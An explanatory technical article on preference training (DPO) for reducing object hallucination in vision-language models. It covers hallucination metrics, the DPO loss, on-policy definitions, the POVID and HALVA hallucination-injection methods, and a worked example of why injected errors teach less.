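# Preference data written by other models: why errors a model would not make teach it less

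## What is preference data, and what changes when another model writes it?

Preference data is training data for language models. Each example contains a prompt, two answers to it, and a label showing which answer is better. Developers use it late in training, once a model can follow instructions, to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely. One common use is to reduce false statements by vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and reply in text. Often a different model from the one being trained writes the two answers, and researchers dispute how much a model can learn from answers, especially mistakes, that it would not have produced itself.

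A vision-language model has three parts: a visual encoder, a connecting module and a language model (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*). The encoder turns the image into a series of vectors, and the connecting module maps them into the space that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each one from a probability distribution over possible next tokens, given the image, the prompt and the tokens already written.

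A hallucination is a statement in the answer that the image does not support. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) show that an early captioning system, Neural Baby Talk, described a photograph with no bench as "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". A rival system, TopDown, correctly wrote "A woman is talking on a cell phone" for the same picture. In another example, a system put a fork next to a plate of broccoli. A model given only the image did not predict a fork, while a model given only the preceding words ranked "fork" first. Across the systems tested, those that hallucinated more also tended to make this word-driven kind of error. A model's errors therefore follow from what it has learned to expect rather than occurring at random, and two models can fail on the same photograph in different ways, or only one of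 them can fail.

Vision-language models make other errors besides mentioning absent objects. In *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023), people corrected the answers of a vision-language model called Muffin. Of their corrections, 41.2% concerned objects, 20.3% positions, 16.5% numbers, 10.0% attributes and 5.3% actions.

### How researchers count hallucinations

Rohrbach and colleagues also introduced the usual measure, CHAIR, which has two versions:

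$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}},\qquad \text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{answers with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all answers}}$$

The caption with the bench mentions three objects, one of them false, so its CHAIRi is 0.33. CHAIRs counts the caption as one bad answer.

Three benchmarks recur in the experiments on preference data. AMBER, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), has a model describe 1,004 images and compares the nouns in each description with a hand-annotated list of objects, so it needs no language model as judge. It reports CHAIR, the hallucination rate (the share of answers with any hallucinated object), coverage (the share of annotated objects the answer mentions), and a score called Cog for objects that annotators expected models to hallucinate. Object HalBench applies both versions of CHAIR to detailed descriptions of photographs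 from COCO, a public image collection with object labels. MMHal-Bench, which Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) built for *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, has 96 open questions about images. GPT-4 rates each answer by comparing it with a human-written answer and a list of what the image contains.

None of these measures is sufficient alone. AMBER's description task counts only objects; separate yes/no questions cover attributes and relations. Hallucination rate also depends on how much a model describes. In the AMBER results, GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6 against 5.5) but a higher hallucination rate (30.7% against 23.6%), because it covered 67.1% of the objects while Qwen-VL covered 49.4%, and a longer list is more likely to contain at least one mistake. A model can also lower its hallucination rate by mentioning less, so coverage should be reported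 alongside it.

MMHal-Bench is so small that one answer changes the hallucination rate by about a percentage point, and Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can score well. They report that GPT-4 agreed with human judgments in 94% of cases when scoring two models' answers. But when Yu and colleagues used the benchmark for *RLHF-V*, they found GPT-4 unreliable at detecting hallucinations because the annotations it works from are incomplete, so they had people detect them instead.

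Yang and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, the open model that many of these experiments start from, and found that it hallucinated in 34.7% of answers on AMBER, 55.7% on Object HalBench and 61% on MMHal-Bench.

### From a preference pair to a change in the model

The two captions of the woman on the phone, together with the photograph and the request for a caption, make a preference pair. TopDown's caption is the preferred answer and Neural Baby Talk's is the rejected one. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, would use only the correct caption. Preference training uses both, and the difference between them shows that the bench is wrong.

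The standard way to train on such pairs is direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It starts from an objective that older methods pursued with reinforcement learning:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

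Here $x$ is the prompt (for a vision-language model, the image and the text together), $y$ is an answer, and the reward $r(x,y)$ is a number for how good the answer is. The trained model gives that answer probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. The reference model, a frozen copy of the trained model from before training, gives it probability $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of $\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over answers that the trained model writes. The objective rewards good answers and penalizes this divergence, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

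This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The best model takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward, and divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model writes the false bench caption three times as often as the correct one, and $\beta$ is 0.1, the value that Yang and colleagues use. If the correct caption's reward is higher by 0.1, its probability relative to the false one rises by a factor of $e$, about 2.7, which makes the two almost equally likely. A reward gap of 0.2 gives a factor of 7.4, and the correct caption becomes about two and a half times as likely as the false one. Because the formula multiplies by the reference probability, an answer that starts out very improbable needs a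 very large reward to become common. Yang and colleagues use this to argue that a correct answer from another writer can be hard to learn.

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over all possible answers. Rafailov and colleagues get rid of it by turning the formula around, so that it gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

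They then assume that the chance of a judge preferring answer $y_w$ over answer $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is the Bradley–Terry model, an old model of paired comparisons. It needs only the difference between two rewards, and the term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that one can compute from the pair and the two models:

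$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Write $\hat r(x,y)$ for $\beta\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$, the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made the answer more likely than it was at the start and negative if less. The gradient of the loss is then

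$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Training steps against this gradient, which pushes the preferred answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down. The factor $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w))$ sets the strength of the push. It is large when the implicit rewards rank the pair wrongly and shrinks towards zero as they favour the preferred answer by a wider margin. At the first step the trained model equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the factor is one half for every pair.

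The loss has no term for who wrote an answer, so authorship can affect it only through the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give to the answer's words.

### Three jobs for another model

If Neural Baby Talk is the model being trained, another model could help build the preference pair in three ways, which differ in how much of Neural Baby Talk's own text they leave in the data.

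Another model could write the rejected answer. In hallucination injection, used by methods such as POVID, someone takes a correct caption from a dataset (the ground-truth answer) and has an external generator insert a false detail, so that the woman is now talking on her phone "under a red umbrella". The generator chose the umbrella, and Neural Baby Talk might never have made that mistake. The bench that Neural Baby Talk did hallucinate doesn't appear in the pair.

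Another model could write or revise the preferred answer. For example, Neural Baby Talk captions a photograph and mentions a bench that isn't there, and a stronger model removes the bench. The rejected answer then contains an own error, a mistake that the trained model makes when it answers by itself, while the preferred answer includes another model's changes. How much the preferred answer differs from what the trained model would write depends on the editing. In *RLHF-V*, where people revised the answers, the corrected answers averaged 64.4 words with 2.65 corrected segments, so they probably kept much of the wording of Muffin, the trained model. An external model that writes a new caption keeps none of the original.

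The other model can also judge answers without writing any. For example, Neural Baby Talk writes several captions, and an external judge decides which is better. The trained model writes every word in the pair, and the judge only labels which caption is preferred. People can also be the judges. Sun and colleagues sampled answers from their own fine-tuned model and paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to pick the less hallucinated answer in 10,000 comparisons. The weakness is that the better of two answers may still contain a hallucination.

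Real datasets mix these roles. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (Yu, Xu et al., 2025) describes pipelines in which a group of existing vision-language models writes the answers and a GPT model ranks them. In such a pipeline, models other than the one being trained can do all the writing and judging.

### Distribution shift

A model, like any other writer, defines a probability distribution over answers. If one writer tends to produce long captions that begin with "The image features" and another writes eight plain words, their distributions barely overlap, even when both describe the photograph correctly. Distribution shift is the difference between the distribution that produced the training answers and that of the model trained on them. In preference data, it can affect the preferred answer, the rejected answer or both. It includes differences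 in mistakes as well as in style.

Rafailov and colleagues recognized this problem when they introduced DPO. Their procedure begins by sampling both answers from the reference model and having people label them, so there is no shift when training starts. They acknowledge that in practice one would rather reuse a public dataset. If the model that wrote the dataset's answers is available, they use it as the reference model. If it is not, they advise fine-tuning on the preferred answers first and starting DPO from the result, which they say "helps mitigate the distribution shift".

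They followed this advice in their dialogue experiment. The dataset held 170,000 conversations, each ending in two answers from an unknown large language model. They fine-tuned a small model, Pythia-2.8B, on the preferred answers and then ran DPO. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model's answers beat the preferred answers in the dataset. In their summarization experiment, they started from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries, and the rated summaries came from a different model with similar training. DPO still won about 61% of comparisons with the reference summaries, against 57% for the reinforcement-learning method PPO. So DPO can work on answers from another model, at least when the two models have had similar training or when fine-tuning has narrowed the gap between them. Neither experiment included pairs that the trained model had written itself, so the results don't show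 how much the shift hurt performance.

Following the advice also makes the preferred answers more probable without directly doing the same for the rejected ones. This hardly matters in the dialogue data, where the same model wrote both answers and they presumably share a style. It might matter more with an injected hallucination. Most of the corrupted caption repeats the correct one and should become more probable along with it, but no preferred answer for that photograph mentions the umbrella, so nothing in the fine-tuning teaches the model to add it.

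Researchers still try the extra step, but they don't treat it as a rule. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), a paper on a different training method, tests every algorithm it compares both with and without the step and keeps whichever setting works best.

### On-policy and off-policy

Researchers usually classify preference data as "on-policy" or "off-policy", terms from reinforcement learning, where the "policy" is the model in training. Strictly, data is on-policy only if the current model sampled it, and it becomes off-policy as soon as an update changes the model. Papers on DPO use the terms more loosely and in different ways. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts pairs as on-policy if they come from the model in training or a recent checkpoint of it, even if they were generated before training began. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) calls answers that the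 model generated before training "off-policy", so the same batch can have opposite labels in the two papers. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) bases the distinction on which model wrote the answers. If Zephyr-7B is in training, answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct are off-policy.

These definitions all go by who wrote the answer. Yang and colleagues go by how likely it is. They call an answer on-policy if

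$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)>\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive threshold. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026), a later method for reducing hallucination, takes over this definition. It has a real advantage, because the DPO loss contains probabilities and no authors. It also allows for the case of a ground-truth answer that people wrote but that the model saw during supervised fine-tuning, which Yang and colleagues treat as on-policy.

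The trouble is that nobody can apply the threshold as it stands. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log\pi(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

with $L$ the number of tokens and $y_{<i}$ the tokens before the $i$-th. Consider a caption of 100 tokens that the model has just written, with an average log-probability of −0.7 per token. That is a fairly confident model, giving each token it picks a chance of about one in two. The sum is −70, and the probability of the whole caption is $e^{-70}$, or about $4\times10^{-31}$. Any threshold that one would ordinarily call small, say one in a billion, excludes it, and the model's own answer comes out as off-policy. Lowering the threshold to let it in does not help. A five-token answer in which the model gives every token a chance of one in a million has a probability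 of $10^{-30}$, which is higher. The caption that the model actually wrote would rank below five tokens of near-gibberish, purely because it is longer.

It does make sense to compare answers, either by checking whether the model gives one a higher probability than another of similar length for the same prompt, or by dividing each sum by $L$ and comparing the averages. The caption then scores −0.7 and the gibberish −13.8, which is the right order. Yang and colleagues also switch to the average in their measurements. To see how DPO affects answers that GPT-4V had revised, they plot the mean log-probability per token for 200 of them. Under this approach, how on-policy an answer is depends on how likely the trained model is to produce something like it.

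An average log-probability can hide a very unlikely token. Suppose a caption has 100 tokens, of which 99 have a log-probability of −0.5 and one, the umbrella, has −12, a chance of about one in 160,000. The average is −0.615, which is higher than that of the caption the model wrote itself. The answer looks comfortably on-policy by its mean, even though the model would practically never choose the one word that makes it a rejected answer. If someone has altered a caption in a few places, the probabilities of the altered tokens are the ones that matter.

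## How do hallucination-injection methods corrupt a correct caption?

Yang and colleagues classify two methods, POVID and HALVA, as hallucination injection. In both, a commercial model rewrites a correct description to make it false. The methods differ in how much of the text the model changes, whether it sees the image, and the training loss they use. POVID also has a second stage that isn't hallucination injection.

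### How POVID gets its false answers

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) draws 17,000 random examples from LLaVA-Instruct-150K, a set of questions and answers about images that was already used to fine-tune LLaVA. The examples include caption requests, simple questions and questions that need some reasoning. The dataset's answer serves as the preferred answer. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model, is given the image, the question and the preferred answer, and writes the rejected one.

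For captions, Zhou and colleagues prompt GPT-4V for a "highly confusing response" that keeps the main meaning of the original but is wrong about the image. They suggest adding objects that often appear in such scenes but are absent from this one, getting numbers or relations wrong, or changing attributes such as colour. They chose these errors because they consider them typical of vision-language models. Earlier work cited in *THRONE* (2024), a paper on measuring hallucination, supports this for co-occurring objects. It found that the most common hallucinations were classes that often appear together in the training data, and *THRONE* uses this finding to choose its own false examples. The inserted details are therefore a guess at what a vision-language model would get wrong, but nothing in this stage checks whether the model in training would make the same errors.

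Zhou and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a photograph of two men in a small boat that has a television on board. GPT-4V made these changes to the dataset's caption:

| Dataset's caption (preferred) | GPT-4V's caption (rejected) | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| two men in a small boat | the men are "equipped with fishing poles" | hallucinatory entity |
| one man is standing near the centre | he is sitting | entity attributes |
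| no mention of fishing | he is "fishing with his fishing pole" | hallucinatory entity |
| the man in a headscarf is watching television | both men are watching it | logical relationship |
| the television adds a "unique touch" | the fishing poles and the television add it | none |

The fishing poles are a good guess, since people in small boats often fish. But GPT-4V also made changes unrelated to errors. It dropped the headscarf and changed the men's "leisurely activity" in the last sentence to a "relaxing day on the water". It kept the rest, including the man rowing, the boats in the background and some speculation that this might be a city river.

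DPO doesn't distinguish the fishing poles from the relaxing day. Both captions open with the same twelve words, which cancel exactly in the loss because the model gives them the same probabilities in both. Then one caption has a full stop and the other has a comma. After that, even identical words follow different text, so their probabilities differ and they no longer cancel exactly. The loss raises the probability of everything after that point in the preferred caption and lowers the probability of everything after it in the rejected one, including the true statement that one man is rowing. Much of this presumably evens out, but DPO can't target only the false words.

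GPT-4V gets a different prompt for questions. If the answer is short and needs no reasoning, GPT-4V makes it wrong, for example by changing a number. If the question needs reasoning, GPT-4V first rewrites the correct answer as a reason followed by a result, then corrupts the reason with false objects, attributes or logic. It changes the result only if the corrupted reason leads to a different one, so a rejected answer can reach the right conclusion through false reasoning. In Zhou and colleagues' example, the question is whether a person is standing next to water. The preferred answer describes a sunset with a lake and concludes yes, while the rejected answer puts the man on an open ice field with buildings in the distance and concludes no. When a question needs reasoning, GPT-4V therefore influences the wording of both answers, though the content of the preferred one still comes from the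 dataset.

In the first stage, which is hallucination injection in the ordinary sense, Zhou and colleagues train LLaVA-1.5-7B on these pairs for three epochs (passes through the data) with standard DPO.

### POVID's second stage: errors from a noisy image

The second stage lasts one more epoch and adds a rejected answer that the trained model produces itself. The idea is to make the image hard to read, so that the model falls back on the preceding words and on what usually goes together. Zhou and colleagues do this by mixing the image with random noise:

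$$x(k)=\sqrt{\bar\xi_k}\;x+\sqrt{1-\bar\xi_k}\;\epsilon$$

In this formula, $x$ is the image alone, $\epsilon$ is the noise, and $\bar\xi_k$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the noise step $k$ grows. For example, at $\bar\xi_k=0.75$ the image is multiplied by about 0.87 and the noise by 0.5. POVID uses $k=500$.

The amount of noise added to the image affects which error the model makes. In one example, the image shows a knife and a plate, and the model must continue a sentence that has just mentioned the knife. With moderate noise, "fork" becomes more likely than "plate". With much more noise, "pixel" becomes the most likely word because the noise is the most conspicuous thing in the image. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the noise low enough that a person would still easily recognize the picture.

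The model doesn't write a whole new caption from the noisy image. It makes one guess per position:

$$y^{n}_{l,i}=\arg\max_{t}\ \pi_\theta\big(t\mid x^{n},\,y_{w,<i}\big)$$

Here $x^n$ is the noisy image together with the prompt, and $y_{w,<i}$ is the preferred answer before position $i$. The model's most likely next token becomes the $i$-th token of the rejected answer. For the next position, the model is given the preferred answer's text, not its own prediction. Suppose the preferred answer is "There are a knife and plate on the table". After "There are a knife and", the model predicts "fork". It is then given "There are a knife and plate" and probably predicts "on", and so forth. The rejected answer is "There are a knife and fork on the table", which differs from the preferred one in a single word.

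Zhou and colleagues want this overlap because it puts the difference where the noise changed the prediction. But it also keeps an error from developing, so the procedure can catch a wrong word that replaces a right one, but not an invented clause. For example, Neural Baby Talk added a bench to the caption "A woman is talking on a cell phone" from the previous section. After "phone", a model might well guess "while" instead of the full stop, but the preferred answer ends there, so the model never gets to write "sitting on a bench".

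The model changes during training and its likely errors change with it, so POVID generates these tokens afresh as training proceeds. The loss then contains both kinds of rejected answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{POVID}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{t}_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{t}_l\mid x)}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{n}_l\mid x^{n})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{n}_l\mid x^{n})}\right)\right]$$

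In the loss, $x$ again stands for the image and the text prompt together. GPT-4V's false answer is $y^t_l$, the noise-induced one is $y^n_l$, and $\alpha$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set the weight of each term. The last term uses the noisy image throughout, so training makes "fork" less likely when the image is noisy, and the method depends on this carrying over to clean images. The same term covers the tokens that the two answers share. The loss makes "on the table" more likely for the clean image and less likely for the noisy one, which rewards the model for making its output depend on the image. That might explain why, in two examples that Zhou and colleagues plot, the trained model gives more attention to the image than LLaVA-1.5 did.

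Yang and colleagues object to hallucination injection because the errors "do not originate from the model itself". This is true of POVID's first stage but not its second, in which the current model picks every token of the added rejected answer, though under unusual conditions. Zhou and colleagues found that each kind of rejected answer lowered CHAIR when used alone and that using both lowered it most, so results for the full method don't show the effect of injection alone.

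### How HALVA gets its false phrases

In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) train models they call HALVA. Their images come from Visual Genome, a collection of 108,000 images with annotations, including short descriptions of regions within each image, such as "man in white shirt and blue jeans". Google's Gemini receives the image and these descriptions and writes a correct answer, under instructions not to add any information. So in HALVA, a model other than the one being trained writes both answers of a descriptive pair, while POVID takes its correct captions from an existing dataset.

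Gemini next rewrites the correct description into a false one. For about 9,000 examples, it has to choose each replacement from a list of objects that co-occur with the original in a large dataset. In a description of fruit at a farmer's market, the options for "pear" included tomato, container and hair, and Gemini picked tomatoes. For another 11,000, Gemini has no list and replaces each object with something of a similar type. A young man in a white shirt and blue jeans, skateboarding in a skate park, becomes a young woman in a black dress and red sneakers, rollerblading in a roller rink. The remaining 1,500 are yes/no questions from an earlier dataset, where swapping "yes" and "no" makes the answer false.

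HALVA's rewrites change much more of the caption than POVID's do. POVID's boat caption has four labelled errors in about 100 words, while HALVA's detailed descriptions average 11.3 altered phrases in 71 words, or about one every six words. The skate park example reads like a correct caption of a different picture rather than a caption with a mistake in it.

Gemini also rewrites the text without seeing the image, so it can't check that a replacement is false, and sometimes the replacement is true. In one of the published training pairs, the correct answer has a man snowboarding down a snowy slope at night, and the "hallucinated" answer has a person snowboarding down a snowy hill at night. That pair can only teach a model to prefer one true description over another. In another pair, a stack of pamphlets becomes a pile of leaflets, alongside other changes that are false. Sarkar and colleagues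 print little more than a dozen descriptive pairs, so two such cases suggest that the problem isn't rare.

POVID's prompt at least gives GPT-4V the image and requires the new caption to be wrong about it. HALVA also has no counterpart to POVID's second stage, so it is the purer case of injection. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) groups HALVA with an older method, HACL, because a language model writes the false text in both. It reports better results when the errors come from the model being trained.

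### HALVA's loss and how it differs from DPO

Because Gemini replaces phrases one for one, every false phrase has a correct counterpart, and the loss can compare just these. Sarkar and colleagues use the example of "A young man in a white shirt" and "A young woman in a black dress". The phrases to compare are "man" with "woman" and "white shirt" with "black dress". Let $p^c_i$ be the probability that the trained model gives to the $i$-th correct phrase, given the image, the prompt and the preceding words of the correct answer. Let $p^h_i$ be the same for the false phrase, given the preceding words of the false answer. With $N$ false phrases, the loss is

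$$\mathcal{L}_a=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}-\log\frac{p^c_i}{p^c_i+p^h_i}$$

The words "A young" and "in a" play no part in this. If one trained on the boat captions this way, the man rowing the boat would play no part either.

Each term equals $-\log\sigma(\log p^c_i-\log p^h_i)$, which has the same logistic shape as the DPO loss. But DPO measures how far each answer's probability has moved from the reference model's, while HALVA compares the trained model's probabilities directly. HALVA's loss therefore pushes harder against a false phrase when the model gives it a higher probability relative to the correct one. Suppose the model gives "white shirt" a probability of 0.2 and "black dress" 0.01. The loss is about 0.05, and the factor that sets the strength of the push, $p^h_i/(p^c_i+p^h_i)$, is also about 0.05. If the false phrase were "blue shirt" and the model gave it 0.3, the loss would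 be 0.92 and the factor 0.6. In DPO the corresponding factor starts at one half for every pair, however unlikely the rejected answer is.

But how likely the model is to produce a phrase depends on the preceding words, and in a HALVA pair those words are often false too. Once a sentence has introduced a young woman in red sneakers who is rollerblading, "roller rink" is a natural continuation, even if the image shows a skate park. The phrase can therefore have a high $p^h_i$ although the model would never have begun such a sentence about this image. Lowering this probability might teach the model to rely on the image when the preceding words suggest something else, which would help against errors caused by those words, such as the fork beside the broccoli.

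Nothing in $\mathcal{L}_a$ keeps the model close to where it started, so Sarkar and colleagues add a second term, a regularizer:

$$\mathcal{L}_d=\sum_{j}\sum_{v}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x_r,y_{r,<j})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v\mid x_r,y_{r,<j})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid x_r,y_{r,<j})},\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_a+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_d$$

This compares the two models' probabilities for every token $v$ in the vocabulary at each position $j$ of a reference answer $y_r$ to a prompt $x_r$. The reference answers don't have to be the ones in the pairs, and Sarkar and colleagues got better results overall with part of the base model's original training data. They set $\alpha$ to 0.4 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. When they lowered it to 0.01 and asked for a one-sentence caption for a painting of a house, the model repeated itself, describing a white house with a pink house with a large white house.

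HALVA's penalty is a KL divergence, like the one in the objective behind DPO, but in the other direction. DPO's penalty averages over what the trained model writes, so it becomes very large if that model starts to write things that the reference model almost never would. HALVA's penalty averages over the reference model's probabilities, so it becomes large if the trained model stops giving probability to tokens that are likely under the reference model, but grows fairly little if it starts giving probability to new ones. It is computed on fixed answers, so the trained model doesn't need to generate any text. Yang and colleagues' argument that a correct answer from another writer is hard to learn relies on DPO's direction, so the argument as it stands doesn't apply to HALVA.

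Sarkar and colleagues also trained a model on their pairs with HA-DPO, an existing method based on DPO. That model did not match HALVA's results, so the injected data alone can't explain them.

### The designers' reasons

Zhou and colleagues favour injection mainly because it starts from an answer that is already correct. If a model writes both answers, both may be wrong, and training may then favour a caption that still includes a hallucinated bench. People can also produce a correct answer by fixing the model's, as they did for RLHF-V. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this works well but object to the cost. Injection needs no human labels beyond those used to make the original dataset, and it can be run on any number of examples.

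Sarkar and colleagues point out that a hallucination can usually be traced to specific words, while it is hard to say which word makes an answer helpful. When LLaVA-1.5-13B described some utensils made of Lego, it listed a fork, a knife, a spoon and a toothpick, and only the toothpick was absent. Two answers sampled independently from a model may differ in length, order and tone as well as in their errors, and the label records only which is better overall. An edited copy of a correct answer keeps most of those other features the same. HALVA preserves more of the original than POVID does, since POVID let GPT-4V reword the boat caption while adding errors.

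The "ground truth" is often another model's work, which weakens the argument from correctness. Yu and colleagues point out that ChatGPT or GPT-4 wrote most visual instruction datasets from text annotations of the images, which in their view "inevitably introduces hallucination". LLaVA's data is an example, since *THRONE* reports that it derives from the object labels and bounding boxes in COCO. *DAMA* (2025), a later paper on preference training, cites two studies that identify noise in instruction data as a cause of hallucination. If a preferred answer mentions something that isn't in the image and GPT-4V leaves that error unchanged, the pair doesn't discourage it. HALVA's correct answers are probably safer because Gemini wrote them using both the images and the annotations, but Gemini could still have misread an image.

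POVID's preferred answers come from LLaVA's own fine-tuning data, so they count as on-policy under Yang and colleagues' definition. For the captions, at least, the model doesn't have to learn an unfamiliar answer. But LLaVA still hallucinated after training on these correct captions. Training on them again may help a little, and the new information in the first stage is in the errors that GPT-4V inserted.

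## Why would errors the model does not make teach it little?

Yang and colleagues state their objection to hallucination injection in two strengths. In the milder version, training makes the ground-truth answer more probable, but the model's own hallucinations are "neither explicitly identified nor substantially diminished". In the stronger version, the model is "unlikely to benefit from training". Both versions concern the rejected answer, and both rest on the same premises:

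1. A different model chose the false details in the rejected answer.
2. Preference training lowers the probability of the errors in the rejected answer.
3. The errors that the trained model makes by itself do not appear in the rejected answers.

If all of this is true, training doesn't directly lower the probability of the model's own errors. It can still do so indirectly, by making a competing word more probable or by changing parameters that the model uses for many different sentences.

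### Do the premises hold?

A model other than the one being trained chose the false details in HALVA's data and in POVID's first stage. This does no harm by itself, because the DPO loss doesn't depend on which model wrote a response. If GPT-4V adds a nonexistent fork to a description where LLaVA would have done the same, the pair trains LLaVA against its own error.

The argument depends on whether the model's own errors are missing from the data. Yang and colleagues infer that they are, based on who wrote the errors in the data, but don't count how often those errors match the model's own. One could check by having LLaVA answer POVID's 17,000 prompts and counting how many of the injected details it produces unaided. It would take less compute to measure the probability that LLaVA gives each injected word at the point where it occurs.

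How much the injected errors overlap with the model's own must depend on the kind of answer. HALVA's data includes some yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer each, so if the model gets one wrong, it makes the injected error. Small counts are similar because they have few plausible wrong numbers. A long caption can go wrong in far more ways, so it is much more believable that the injected errors are ones the model would not make.

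Good evidence supports the premise that training lowers the probability of the rejected errors. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked how the probabilities of many answers change as a model trains. They ran DPO on small text-only models, using 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets whose answers the models had not written. The rejected answers became steadily less probable. The preferred answers eventually did too, but more slowly. The loss allows this because it depends only on the gap between the two.

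But lowering a word's probability is useful only if the model might have written that word. In the earlier caption, the model gave "umbrella" a chance of about one in 160,000. Lowering this to one in a billion would not change any caption that a user is likely to see.

Lowering the probability of a single word could also use up the pair's training signal. The DPO loss adds up log-probabilities over the whole answer, so one word can account for a large part of the gap between the two answers. Suppose the log-probability of "umbrella" in the rejected answer falls from −12 to −40 and nothing else changes. With $\beta=0.1$, the factor that scales the pair's gradient drops from 0.5 to 0.06. The pair then contributes little more to training, although the model describes the photograph just as it did before. This is an extreme case, because in practice the probabilities of other words would change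 too.

### An example with one word

Suppose a model has written "There are a knife and" and must choose the next word. The image shows a plate. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose that there are only three candidates, each a single token: "plate", which is true, with probability 0.35; "fork", the model's own error, with 0.60; and "fishing pole", which another model injected, with 0.05. The numbers are invented for illustration. A language model computes a score $z_k$, called a logit, for each candidate $k$ and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

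$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

We also assume that the logits are independent, so training can change one without affecting the others. Real models don't work like this, and we drop the assumption in the last part of this section.

Let $e_w$ be the vector with a 1 at the preferred word and zeros elsewhere, and $e_l$ the same for the rejected word. DPO moves the logits in the direction

$$\nabla_z\log p_w-\nabla_z\log p_l=(e_w-p)-(e_l-p)=e_w-e_l$$

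The vector of current probabilities, $p$, cancels. A step therefore raises the preferred word's logit, lowers the rejected word's logit by the same amount and leaves all the others alone. With a step of 0.5, the probabilities change as follows:

| | plate | fork | fishing pole | log-odds of plate over fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.54 |
| one step, "fork" rejected | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.05 | +0.46 |
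| one step, "fishing pole" rejected | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| two steps, "fishing pole" rejected | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.01 | +0.46 |

Whether the rejected word is "fork" or "fishing pole", one step raises the log-odds of "plate" over it by exactly 1, so the DPO loss falls equally. But the log-odds of "plate" over "fork" rise by 1 when "fork" is the rejected word and by only 0.5 when "fishing pole" is. After one step with the injected error, "fishing pole", the model would still most likely write "fork".

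A second step puts "plate" ahead. By then the DPO factor has shrunk only from 0.5 to 0.475 with $\beta=0.1$, so the second step is nearly as large as the first (the table treats them as equal). Injection works at half speed in this example, which fits the milder version of the objection fairly well, but not the claim that the model is unlikely to benefit.

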